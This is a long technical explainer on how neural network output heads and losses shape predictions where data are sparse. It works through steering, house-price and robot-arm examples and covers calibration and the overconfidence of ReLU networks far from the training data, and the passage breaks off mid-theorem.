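# How a neural network's output head shapes its predictions where data are sparse

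## What an output head is, and what low density means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of measurements and returns a prediction. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known correct answers, computes a penalty for each error using a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The output head is the last layer or layers of the network. Together with the loss, it determines whether a prediction is one number, a bell curve, a list of probabilities, or a random draw from a learned distribution. Where training examples are scarce, they constrain the prediction only weakly, and the form of the head can then determine whether the answer is sensible, impossible, or wrong but assigned a high probability.

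The simplest network is hardly more than an output head applied to features that are already known. The textbook chapter *Linear Regression* estimates the sale price of a house from two features, its floor area and its age, by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results to a constant. Nobody can list the useful features of a photograph in advance, so the earlier layers compute them. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) write the resulting list of numbers as $\phi(x)$, for an input $x$, and treat the head as a separate part that turns $\phi(x)$ into an answer $y$. In practice the two are less separate, because ordinary training adjusts all the layers together, and a different head usually leads to different features.

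### The heads

A point head outputs one value per target, often through a single linear layer:

$$\hat y = w^\top \phi(x) + b$$

For a house it might return 300,000 dollars and nothing else. A Gaussian head returns two numbers, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which together describe a bell curve over possible prices:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma(x)}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma(x)^2}\right)$$

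One bell curve has one peak, and some questions have several distinct correct answers. Suppose a listing omits whether the house floods, and that such houses sell for about 250,000 dollars if they do and 400,000 if they do not. Each of the two prices is a mode, a separate peak of the distribution. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, introduced a head for such cases, which adds up $m$ bell curves with weights $\alpha_i(x)$ that also depend on the input:

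$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\,\mu_i(x),\sigma_i(x)^2\big)$$

With enough curves and a large enough network, this mixture head can approximate any distribution of answers as closely as desired, though the designer must still choose $m$ by hand. Physicists working with the ANTARES undersea neutrino telescope use a mixture head because they need an uncertainty for each estimate to pick out the reliable ones (*Deep Learning Framework for Enhanced Neutrino Reconstruction of Single-line Events*, 2025).

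Categories need something else. The chapter *Softmax Regression* imagines a retailer that numbers ten kinds of clothing from 1 to 10 and fits a point head to the numbers. A prediction of 5.5 would then lie halfway between a coat and a sandal. A softmax classifier instead computes one score $o_j$ per class and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\hat p_j=\frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_k \exp(o_k)}$$

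Scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The largest, 0.69, is the confidence. The probabilities add up to 1 over the listed classes, so even for a picture of a teapot, the network divides all the probability among cat, chicken and dog unless the designer has added a class for everything else.

A binned head applies the same formula to a number by dividing its range into intervals and treating each interval as a class. *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification* (2025) describes this as the most common way to turn a numeric problem into a classification problem. The forecasting model Chronos, for example, divides the range from −15 to 15 into 4,096 bins, each about 0.007 wide. Such a head can produce a distribution of any shape, including one with two peaks, though it can't show detail finer than a bin. But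 Gillman, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fourier Head* that it contains no information about the order of the bins, so shuffling their labels before training doesn't change the predictions. The network has to learn from data that bin 1,000 is next to bin 1,001. Song and Bahri reduce the number of classes with a head that produces a number digit by digit, so three choices among ten digits replace one choice among a thousand bins.

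A flow head turns random noise into an output over several learned steps. It adds the features $\phi(x)$ as an extra input to a recipe that Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, set out. For each training example the program draws a noise value $z_0$ from a bell curve and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and marks a point part of the way from the noise to the correct answer, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\,y$. The head then has to predict the velocity that leads straight from the noise to the answer, and its loss is

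$$\big\|\,v_\theta(z_t,t,\phi(x))-(y-z_0)\,\big\|^2$$

If the noise is −1, the answer 3 and the time 0.25, the point lies at 0 and the correct velocity is 4. At prediction time $y$ is unknown, so the program draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities in small steps until $t=1$. Each draw of noise gives a new output, and many outputs together show the distribution of answers. The speech generator in *Voxtral TTS* (2026) uses a three-layer head and takes eight steps for each frame of sound. Diffusion heads work similarly; Lipman and colleagues treat them as one way of building the path from noise to data.

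### Losses as likelihoods

Most of these heads output a probability distribution, which suggests one rule for choosing the loss: make the observed answers as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is a product over its examples. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the negative log-likelihood:

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

For a softmax head this is the cross-entropy loss. In the example with three animals, the loss is 0.37 if the picture is a chicken, which had probability 0.69, and 2.30 if it is a dog, which had probability 0.10. Binned heads use the same loss with bins as classes, and mixture heads use minus the logarithm of the weighted sum of curves. For a Gaussian head the loss on one example works out as

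$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is fixed at the same value for every input, the left-hand term is a constant and the right-hand term is the squared error multiplied by a constant, so the weights that minimise this loss also minimise the squared error. A point head trained with squared error is in this sense a Gaussian head with a fixed width. If the width can vary, the loss for a given miss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the miss. For a miss of 2, the loss is 2.92 if $\sigma$ is 1, 2.11 if $\sigma$ is 2, and 2.43 if $\sigma$ is 4. The head can therefore learn its width without uncertainty labels on the training examples.

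Other assumptions about the noise give other losses. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, gives absolute error, and for counts, the Poisson distribution gives its own loss. Bishop notes that squared error does not require the answers to follow a bell curve, and that it does not distinguish a bell curve from any other distribution with the same mean and overall variance.

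Unlike the other heads, the flow head is trained with a squared error on velocities, not the likelihood of an answer. Lipman and colleagues explain that early flow models did maximise likelihood, which required simulating the whole path during training, and that the newer loss avoids this simulation. Squared error still produces averages here, but they are averages of directions along the path rather than of finished answers. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) describes how the network averages the conflicting directions that pass through the same point, which bends the paths from noise to data.

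### Two meanings of low density

Bishop writes the probability of meeting an input together with its answer as a product:

$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

Either factor can be small. If $p(x)$ is small, the input, such as a castle in a record of suburban house sales, lies in a sparse input region. If $p(y\mid x)$ is small for values between two modes, those values form an output gap. For the listing that omits the flooding, a price of 325,000 dollars falls in such a gap, and would even if the record held a million such listings.

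The two problems call for different remedies, as Bishop's analysis of squared error makes clear. For a single output, the expected loss of a network $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\tfrac12\int\big[f(x)-\langle y\mid x\rangle\big]^2\,p(x)\,dx\;+\;\tfrac12\int \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $\langle y\mid x\rangle$ is the average of the correct answers at $x$. The left-hand integral is weighted by $p(x)$, so where inputs are rare, a prediction can be far off and add almost nothing to the training loss. The right-hand integral does not depend on the network. It measures the spread of correct answers around their average, which stays in the loss however much data one collects.

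A mixture head trained on plenty of suburban sales can learn both prices for the ambiguous listing and assign little probability to the gap between them. For the castle, it will still return a set of bell curves, but the network weights that produce them were learned from suburban houses. A point head can have the opposite problem. It may do tolerably well on the castle if price really does rise in proportion to floor area, but it will still put the ambiguous listing at 325,000.

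### Uncertainty and calibration

The terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty reflect the same division. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates them with a network that classifies handwritten digits. A scrawl between a 1 and a 7 creates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variation in the answer, because people who wrote that shape sometimes meant 1 and sometimes 7. A photograph of a shirt creates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, because its training data contain nothing relevant to shirts. The shirt is also an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one drawn from a different distribution from the training inputs. A softmax can learn to give 0.5 to each of two overlapping digits because the training data contain such cases, but the softmax formula alone does not lower the confidence for the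 shirt.

Whether a confidence deserves belief is a question of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it by frequency: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure departures from this they sort predictions by confidence into $M$ groups and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of the group:

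$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If half of a network's predictions have confidence 0.8 and the other half 0.6, and 60% of each half are right, the error is 0.1. *Understanding Model Calibration*, an introduction from the machine-learning conference ICLR, reviews the measure's known drawbacks. One is that predictions can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The weighting matters more for sparse data, because a region that supplies five test examples in ten thousand barely changes the total, however bad the predictions there are.

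### Three failures

An impossible output is one that could not be correct for any input. An exercise in *Linear Regression* gives the example of a house price predicted as a Gaussian with a mean of 50,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 100,000, which puts about 31% of the probability on negative prices. Predicting the logarithm of the price removes the problem, because no logarithm corresponds to a negative price. Song and Bahri had a similar problem with a point head trained on only about ten examples. Its errors became extremely large unless they added a function that squeezes the output into the allowed range. A binned head cannot predict values outside its range, which helps unless the true value is also outside it.

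Averaging across modes puts the prediction in an output gap. Suppose the training data show drivers passing a fallen branch on the left and on the right. Both answers are correct, but the average of the two steering angles leads straight into the branch. A check on the allowed range would catch a negative price but not this error, because steering straight ahead is possible and usually right.

A network is overconfident when it assigns its predictions higher probabilities than its accuracy warrants. Guo and colleagues give the example of a car that detects pedestrians and obstacles with a neural network and should rely on its other sensors when the network's confidence is low. If the confidence stays high on a road unlike any in the training data, the car gets no signal to rely on those sensors.

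### What each kind of evidence can show

Song and Bahri prove a theorem about the error in estimating a smooth distribution with $2^k$ bins and $N$ examples. Narrower bins reduce one part of the error but increase another, $2^k/N$, because each bin receives fewer examples. With 16,384 examples, the best choice in their test was about 32 bins, as predicted. With 1,024 examples and more than 512 bins, the binned head still followed the formula closely, but the head that works digit by digit had much lower error than the formula predicts. This mismatch may come from the proof's assumptions that the head can fit any distribution over the bins and that training finds the best fit. Song and Bahri suspect that actual training favoured smooth distributions and so ignored some of the noise.

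In a small experiment, the researcher constructs the data and so knows the right answer. Gillman and colleagues trained a small network with an ordinary binned head on a distribution with two peaks, and could see that it blurred the peaks together and reproduced random noise from the training set. Such a result shows that a failure can happen, and often why. It is still unclear how common the failure is in large networks, and Pearce and colleagues warn that intuitions from two-dimensional pictures can be misleading for deep networks.

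Benchmark measurements use trained networks and realistic data but allow less control. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same collection of small photographs. The shallow network's average confidence matched its accuracy, while the deep network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Both had softmax heads, so the head alone cannot explain the difference. In their tests, greater depth and less regularization (penalties that keep the weights small) were associated with worse calibration, but they did not claim a cause.

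Swapping the head comes closest to isolating its effect. Song and Bahri gave every head in their comparison access to the same kind of encoder, the part that computes $\phi(x)$, and kept their own head below 10% of the network's weights so that it could not do much of the encoder's work. On robots, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, compared four heads, pairing both discrete and continuous actions with both regression and flow. A swap can still mislead, because the new head may add layers and change the loss as well as the form of the output. *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification* controls for the extra layer by including a network that has the added softmax layer but is still trained with squared error.

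Systems in use show that a head works at full scale in a complete product or instrument. They rarely show that the head is the reason the system works, because the designers chose the data, architecture and head together, and sometimes chose the head for its speed. In *Voxtral TTS*, for example, the flow head needs 8 steps per frame, while producing the sound codes one after another would take 36.

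## What each loss asks for when several answers are correct

A network with unlimited training data and enough flexibility to fit any function could reach the lowest possible average loss at every input separately. Its prediction at each input would then depend only on the loss, the form of the head and the distribution of correct answers. A short calculation gives this ideal prediction for each head. If the ideal prediction is bad, a lack of data doesn't explain the failure, because more examples bring the network closer to that prediction.

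The running example assigns steering values to the car approaching a fallen branch, the obstacle. Human drivers who see the same view steer to −1 half the time and to +1 the other half, and any value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. Nothing in the camera image shows which side a driver will choose. Henning's *Why an MSE Loss Might Make Your Self-Driving Car Crash* describes a real counterpart, a highway lane that splits in two. Henning recalls that almost everyone in the self-driving literature trained steering predictors with squared error.

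### Squared and absolute error

Call the prediction $a$ and the correct answer $y$. The average squared error is

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(a+1)^2=a^2+1$$

The average loss is lowest at $a=0$, the middle of the obstacle, where it is 1. A network that always steered to +1 would pass the obstacle safely every time, but its average loss would be 2, because half of the drivers in the data went to −1 and each contributes a squared error of 4.

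For any other distribution, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb E\big[(a-y)^2\mid x\big]=2\big(a-\mathbb E[y\mid x]\big)=0$$

The ideal prediction is therefore the conditional mean, the average of the correct answers for that input. This is often a sensible value. ml-notes' *The dangers of L2 (or any other unimodal regression) loss* gives the example of a person's height, which many small factors push up or down, so the mean is also a typical height. It contrasts this with the distance a car will travel in the next five seconds as it nears a yellow traffic light. The car will probably either stop before the line or hurry through, and the average of the two distances matches neither outcome.

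For absolute error, the derivative of the average loss is the probability that $y$ lies below $a$ minus the probability that it lies above. It is zero when the two are equal, so the ideal prediction is the median, or, as Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, puts it, any median. The steering example has infinitely many. For every $a$ from −1 to 1 the average error is

$$\tfrac12(1-a)+\tfrac12(1+a)=1$$

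so both correct answers tie with the middle of the obstacle, and training could end anywhere in between. The tie is fragile. If 51% of drivers go right, the average error becomes $1-0.02a$ and the best prediction jumps to +1, while the mean moves only to 0.02. But the median is not always a common answer either. If one driver in 500 steers straight at the obstacle and the rest split evenly, the median is 0.

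### Gaussian likelihood

Averaged over the correct answers, the loss of a Gaussian head is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\mathbb E\big[(y-\mu)^2\big]}{2\sigma^2}$$

For any width, the best $\mu$ is again the mean, because the mean minimises the expected squared error. With $\mu$ at the mean, the expectation in the numerator is the true variance $v$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $1/(2\sigma^2)=v/(2\sigma^4)$, so $\sigma^2=v$. In the steering example, every answer is 1 away from the mean of 0, so the ideal Gaussian head outputs $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$.

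Both numbers are right, but the bell curve they describe is a poor guide to steering. If we sample from it at random, 38% of samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5 and hit the obstacle. Another 13% lie beyond ±1.5, further than any driver steered. The density is highest at 0, at about 1.65 times the density at either correct answer.

Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, trained networks on a one-dimensional problem with two modes of this kind. A Gaussian head with a fixed width learned only the mean of the distribution. Designers often set that width arbitrarily, and a small value makes a bad prediction look certain. In the steering example, a standard deviation of 0.1 would put more than 99.999% of the probability inside the obstacle. With an adjustable width, the head also learned the variance. They note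 that the car would still crash, but that the large variance at least prevents a confident prediction. However, the variance doesn't show that there are two precise answers.

### Cross-entropy over bins

Now divide the range from −1.5 to 1.5 into three bins of width 1, so that the middle bin covers exactly the obstacle. If the true probability of bin $k$ is $p_k$ and the head outputs $q_k$, the average cross-entropy is

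$$-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k+\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The network cannot change the first sum on the right. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the head outputs the true probability of every bin. Here those probabilities are 0.5 for the left, 0 for the obstacle and 0.5 for the right, which give a loss of 0.69. Giving the obstacle 0.2 and each side 0.4 raises the loss to 0.92.

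Bishop points out that cross-entropy, like squared error, leads to a conditional average. Squared error averages the answers as numbers, so −1 and +1 give 0. Cross-entropy averages their class codes, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which gives the bin probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5). Cervera and colleagues note more generally that a softmax with a flexible enough network behind it can represent any distribution over its classes, whereas a Gaussian head can represent only a small subset of the distributions over a continuous range, no matter how large the network is.

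### Answers with several parts

Suppose the car must choose two successive steering values. Half of the drivers go left twice and half go right twice, and changing sides halfway means hitting the obstacle. A common and fast design gives each step its own softmax and computes both at once. The probability of a pair is then the product of two separate probabilities, and the loss splits into a sum:

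$$-\mathbb E\big[\ln q_1(y_1)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\ln q_2(y_2)\big]$$

Each term is lowest when the softmax matches the marginal, the distribution of that step alone, which is 0.5 left and 0.5 right. Multiplying the two marginals gives each of the four pairs a probability of 0.25, so half the probability falls on left-right and right-left, which no driver chose. Yi and colleagues call this factorization error and measure it in robots. It occurs even though both marginals are correct. The ideal output would be the same if the two steps were independent in the data.

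The error grows quickly with length. Only two of the $2^n$ equally likely sequences of $n$ steps are coherent, so the coherent share is $2^{1-n}$. That is 1/16 for five steps and would be about one in eight million for 24.

Researchers in machine translation encountered the problem earlier. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares a network that chooses all its words independently to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others chose. "Thank you" can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank". If the panel can produce both, it can also produce "Danke Dank", which combines the first word of one with the second word of the other.

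The same fault appears in diffusion language models when they fill in several missing words at once. In *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model completing "He is from" with "San York", a mixture of San Diego and New York. The same network gets the name right when it fills in one word at a time, so it must have learned which words belong together. They argue that even a network of infinite capacity would fail if its output had to be a product of independent distributions. They call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the best possible product the misspecification gap. In the steering example, the gap is $(n-1)\ln 2$, or 0.69 for two steps and 2.77 for five. *ParallelBench* (2025) states the general result as a lower bound for any model of this form, set by how strongly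 the words depend on each other.

#### Taking the most likely bin

Many systems take the most likely bin at each step instead of sampling, which sometimes removes the problem. If 60% of drivers go left twice and 40% go right twice, independent sampling picks the same side at both steps only 52% of the time. The most likely bin is left at both steps, so a car that takes it always passes safely. It never goes right, but that hardly matters if one good answer is enough. At an even split, tiny errors in the learned probabilities decide each step separately, so the two choices can disagree.

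The method can also fail when there are no ties and the marginals are perfect. Suppose 40% of drivers steer left twice, 30% steer right twice, and 30% go straight for one step and then right. The most likely choice is left at the first step, with 40%, and right at the second, with 60%. No driver steered left and then right, but the product of the marginals gives this pair 0.24, more than any other pair. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example with words, in which "Harry Wars" becomes the most likely title although "Harry Potter" is the coherent one. Yi and colleagues illustrate a similar failure in a simulated pushing task, where the more likely of two movements changes partway through the planned sequence.

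One remedy is to give the second softmax the first choice as an input, so that after a left it can assign all its probability to left. The steps must then run one after another. Discrete flow, one of the heads that Yi and colleagues compare, is a compromise. It can start with every position blank and fill in the positions over several passes, with each pass using the positions already filled in as input. If the two steering steps are each equally likely to be filled in on any of $N$ passes, they are filled in on the same pass with probability $1/N$, and half of those pairs disagree. An ideal head would therefore produce an incompatible pair with probability $1/(2N)$, which is 50% with one pass and 5% with ten.

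Li and colleagues instead add a small layer that directly represents dependencies between words and can be trained while the rest of the network stays frozen. With 64 passes, the layer raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 34.0% to 56.4%. So changing the form of the output can recover much of what the independent softmaxes lose, even when the features were already good.

### Values outside the possible range

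A waiting time can't be negative. If the true waiting times have a mean of 2 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.5, the ideal Gaussian head outputs these values and so puts 9% of its probability below zero. More data would not reduce this share, because it comes from the shape of the Gaussian curve. The ideal point prediction under squared error is the average of the correct answers, which can't be negative because it always lies between the smallest and largest of them, though it can still fall into an output gap.

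Predicting the logarithm rules out negative values but changes what a point prediction means. If the logarithms of the waiting times have a bell-shaped distribution, a point head trained on them with squared error learns their mean. Converting that mean back to minutes gives the median waiting time, here 1.6 minutes, rather than the mean of 2. Someone who added up these predictions to plan a day's staffing would underestimate the total by 20%.

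A binned head cannot predict a value outside the range its bins cover. Yi and colleagues clip each robot movement to a fixed range, which they divide into 512 bins, so their binned heads cannot reproduce a demonstrated movement outside that range.

Training can push a softmax's probability for any bin within the range toward zero but never to exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive. In the example with three bins, the obstacle bin's score must be 6.2 below the other two for its probability to fall to one in a thousand, and 13.1 below for one in a million. A probability of one in a thousand still matters for a car that samples its steering thousands of times.

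Small leftover probabilities distort the mean more when the range is very wide. Song and Bahri describe a version of their digit-by-digit head that also produces a sign and an exponent, so it can represent both very small and very large numbers. If it gave a probability of one in a million to a value of a billion, that value would add 1,000 to the mean. They suggest filtering out unlikely digits or using a summary such as the median, which a rare outlier barely affects.

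### Mixture density networks

Bishop's mixture density network keeps several modes without dividing the range into bins. Written out, its loss on one example is

$$-\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\mu_i(x),\sigma_i(x)^2\big)$$

A softmax turns some of the last layer's outputs into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, an exponential turns others into positive widths $\sigma_i$, and the rest are used unchanged as the means $\mu_i$.

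To see what minimises this loss, take one training example and ask what share of its predicted density comes from curve $i$:

$$\pi_i=\frac{\alpha_i\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}$$

Bishop shows that at the minimum of the loss, each curve's weight equals its average share across the correct answers, and each curve's mean is the average of those answers weighted by its shares. Each mean is therefore still an average, but mainly of the answers near that curve. With a single curve, the share is always 1 and the head is the ordinary Gaussian head.

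If the drivers' answers scatter around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, two curves centred on those answers, each with a weight of 0.5 and a width of 0.1, have an average loss of −0.19, against 1.42 for the best single curve. Without any scatter, the loss would fall without limit as the curves narrowed. The head can also represent the two steering steps that must agree, with one curve at left-left and the other at right-right. The two steps can be independent within each curve because the choice of curve links them.

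#### The robot arm

Bishop tested the network on a simulated arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. Calculating the hand's position from the two joint angles is easy. Controlling the arm requires finding the angles that put the hand in a desired position, and many positions can be reached in two ways, with the elbow up or down. For any such position, the average of the two elbow angles is the angle of a straight arm. A network trained with squared error predicted this average, so it straightened the arm and put the hand on the outer edge of its reach.

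Both kinds of network learned from the same 1,000 random arm positions and were tested on another 1,000. The typical distance between the desired and actual hand positions was 0.0578 with squared error and 0.0053 with a mixture of two curves, about eleven times smaller. In a simpler problem with one input and one output, the mixture network also gave a better average where only one answer was correct. Bishop attributes this to the squared-error network having to fit a single curve through all the data, so a poor fit where several answers are correct also worsens the fit elsewhere.

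Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, found a similar gain on the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaotic motion whose path traces two lobes. Their networks predicted one small step at a time from noisy observations. With matching architectures, replacing squared error with a mixture head reduced the mismatch between predicted and true paths by a factor of 27. Adding memory of earlier steps halved the remaining mismatch, and only the version with both the mixture head and memory reproduced the two lobes without distortion.

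#### Why training can miss the ideal

A mixture head can represent both modes and still fail to learn them. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, describe two ways training can get stuck. One wide curve can cover several modes, or several curves can settle on the same mode. If one wide curve covers both steering answers, the mixture head has learned the same solution as the Gaussian head, and its most likely prediction steers into the obstacle.

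They tested this with data that follow two mirrored waves, so that most inputs have two equally likely answers. They measured the entropy of the weights, which is 0.693 when two curves have equal weight and 0 when one curve has all of it. Ordinary training averaged between 0.41 and 0.56 at three different learning rates, with large differences between runs. Their own method reached 0.693 at all three. It takes larger steps for wide curves and smaller ones for narrow curves, so a curve stretched over two modes can escape more easily. The improvement was less clear on real data. On a set of Boston house prices, the new method overfitted the training data and gave the test data a lower likelihood than ordinary training did. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) reports that mixture heads tend to overfit, and that the techniques used to prevent overfitting can cause the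 modes to collapse.

### Why flow heads can keep several modes

A flow head learns averages of velocities, which depend on the current point $z$ and the time $t$ as well as the input. As the point moves from noise toward an answer, its position gives more information about which answer it belongs to.

The steering example is simple enough to calculate. If the noise comes from a standard bell curve, the ideal velocity is

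$$v(z,t)=\frac{\tanh\!\big(zt/(1-t)^2\big)-z}{1-t}$$

The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and its value in the formula is the average correct answer among all the training paths that pass through $z$ at time $t$. At $t=0$ this average is 0 because the noise contains no information about the answer, so every point starts moving toward the obstacle. For a point at $z=0.2$, the average is 0.38 when $t=0.5$ and 0.999 when $t=0.8$. By then nearly every path through that point leads to +1, so averaging does no harm.

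This also explains why flow heads need several steps. With a single step from $t=0$, the head follows the initial velocity for the whole interval and returns exactly 0, the same answer as a point head. Even with perfectly learned velocities, two equal steps leave 42% of samples in the obstacle, slightly more than a Gaussian head does. Four steps leave about 4%, and eight leave less than 0.1%.

Real networks learn the velocities only approximately, and they have the most difficulty between the modes. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *E0* that the process is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. Noise just below zero must therefore end at −1 and noise just above zero at +1, which requires a very abrupt change in velocity. At $t=0.9$, the ideal velocity near the centre changes 890 times as fast as $z$. A network that smooths this change sends some samples into the gap. Guilhoto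 and colleagues call the result a probability bridge, and they saw such bridges in a problem with several correct answers per input, even with 10,000 training examples.

Guilhoto and colleagues also found that a flow head needed more data than a mixture head. In one test, the network had to predict a system's path from its starting point alone, while a hidden setting determined whether the path settled down or grew without bound. With 50 training examples, the negative log-likelihood on new cases was 86 for the mixture head and 691 for the flow head. With 10,000, the two were similar. The comparison favours the mixture head in one respect, because only the mixture head is trained to minimise this measure. The answers were also low-dimensional and easy to describe with a few curves, and Guilhoto and colleagues say that mixtures remain hard to scale to large, unstructured outputs such as images.

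### Choosing one answer from a distribution

A car can carry out only one steering command at a time, so a system that predicts a distribution still needs a rule for picking one value from it. Suppose a binned head has correctly learned to assign probability 0.5 to steering left around an obstacle and 0.5 to steering right. If the program returns the mean of that distribution, the car still drives into the obstacle.

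The losses from the start of the section apply again here, this time to the learned distribution. As Song and Bahri note, the mean minimises squared error, the median minimises absolute error, and the mode minimises an error that counts every miss equally. Suppose 60% of drivers go right and 40% go left, and the head has learned this exactly:

| Rule | Steering value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | hits the obstacle |
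| Median | +1 | passes |
| Mode | +1 | passes |
| Random sample | +1 (60%) or −1 (40%) | passes |

Sampling preserves the variety of the answers, which is useful for a speech generator or a planner that compares options. But a car that draws a new sample every tenth of a second may swerve from side to side. Using the mode avoids this as long as the mixture weights don't change much, but the mode jumps when another answer becomes more likely. Bishop shows such jumps in his one-input example and treats them as correct because the best answer there switches branches.

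For a mixture head, "most likely" can mean either the highest point of the density or the centre of the curve with the largest weight. For well-separated curves over a single output, the highest point is roughly at the centre of the curve with the largest ratio of weight to width, $\alpha_i/\sigma_i$. A curve with a weight of 0.9 and a width of 0.5 has a ratio of 1.8, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a width of 0.01 has a ratio of 10, so the highest point is at an answer that occurs only a tenth of the time. Bishop prefers the largest weight for problems with distinct branches, partly because sparse data can make some widths artificially small.

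The choice of loss also affects which forecaster looks best. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician gave the true mean for each day, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error of the three, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but gave the median instead of the mean had an error of 0.86. A comparison of output heads can mislead in the same way if it scores a mean with absolute error or a median with squared error.

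### Finite data and unseen inputs

All these ideals depend on the network being able to learn the whole distribution of answers for each input. In a real dataset, each photograph of a road usually appears once, with one steering value. A network with unlimited capacity could reach the lowest training loss by memorising that value. A binned head would put nearly all its probability on the observed bin, and a Gaussian head would shrink its width toward zero. The network can learn both modes only if it treats similar photographs alike, and the loss does not define which photographs are similar.

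Small samples also distort the weights of the modes. If ten drivers each choose a side at random, there is about a one in three chance that at least seven go the same way, which would look like a preference that doesn't exist. A flexible head reproduces these chance imbalances more readily than a simple one. Cervera and colleagues warn that a flexible head probably needs more data to find the right distribution.

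Rare inputs add little to the average loss, and an input that never occurs in training, such as a snow-covered road in a dataset recorded in summer, adds nothing. The prediction for the snowy road therefore depends on how the network's layers extend the function learned from the summer data. In Cervera and colleagues' one-dimensional problem, their most flexible model, a flow trained by maximum likelihood, captured both modes within the range of the training data but behaved arbitrarily outside it.

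## What the mathematics of the network implies far from the training data

The functions inside a network's layers determine how its predictions continue beyond the training data. For the most widely studied kind of network, the predictions' behaviour far from that data follows from a short argument.

### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone:

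$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$$

For any given input, each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its weighted sum to the next layer. If we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum for each output:

$$f(x)=Vx+a$$

The weights $V$ and constants $a$ stay the same until the input moves far enough to switch a unit on or off. The network is therefore piecewise affine, which means it divides the input space into flat-sided regions, and in each region its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, note that convolutions, skip connections and pooling keep this property.

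Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outward along a ray from the origin. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. The ray therefore can't leave a region and come back. After a finite number of crossings it stays in one region, where every output changes linearly with $\alpha$.

Suppose a network with one input $x$ and one hidden unit $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ chooses between classes A and B using two logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose also that the logit of A minus the logit of B is $2h-1$. This difference is $2x-1$ when $x$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise.

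### Confidence tends to 1

With two classes, a lead of $d$ in the logits gives the leading class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. At $x=1$ the lead is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At $x=5$ the lead is 9 and the confidence is 0.9999. If all the training data lie between −1 and 1, no example supports this increase, which comes entirely from extending the line beyond the data.

Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose that in every region, no two classes have the same row of weights in $V$. Then for almost any input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

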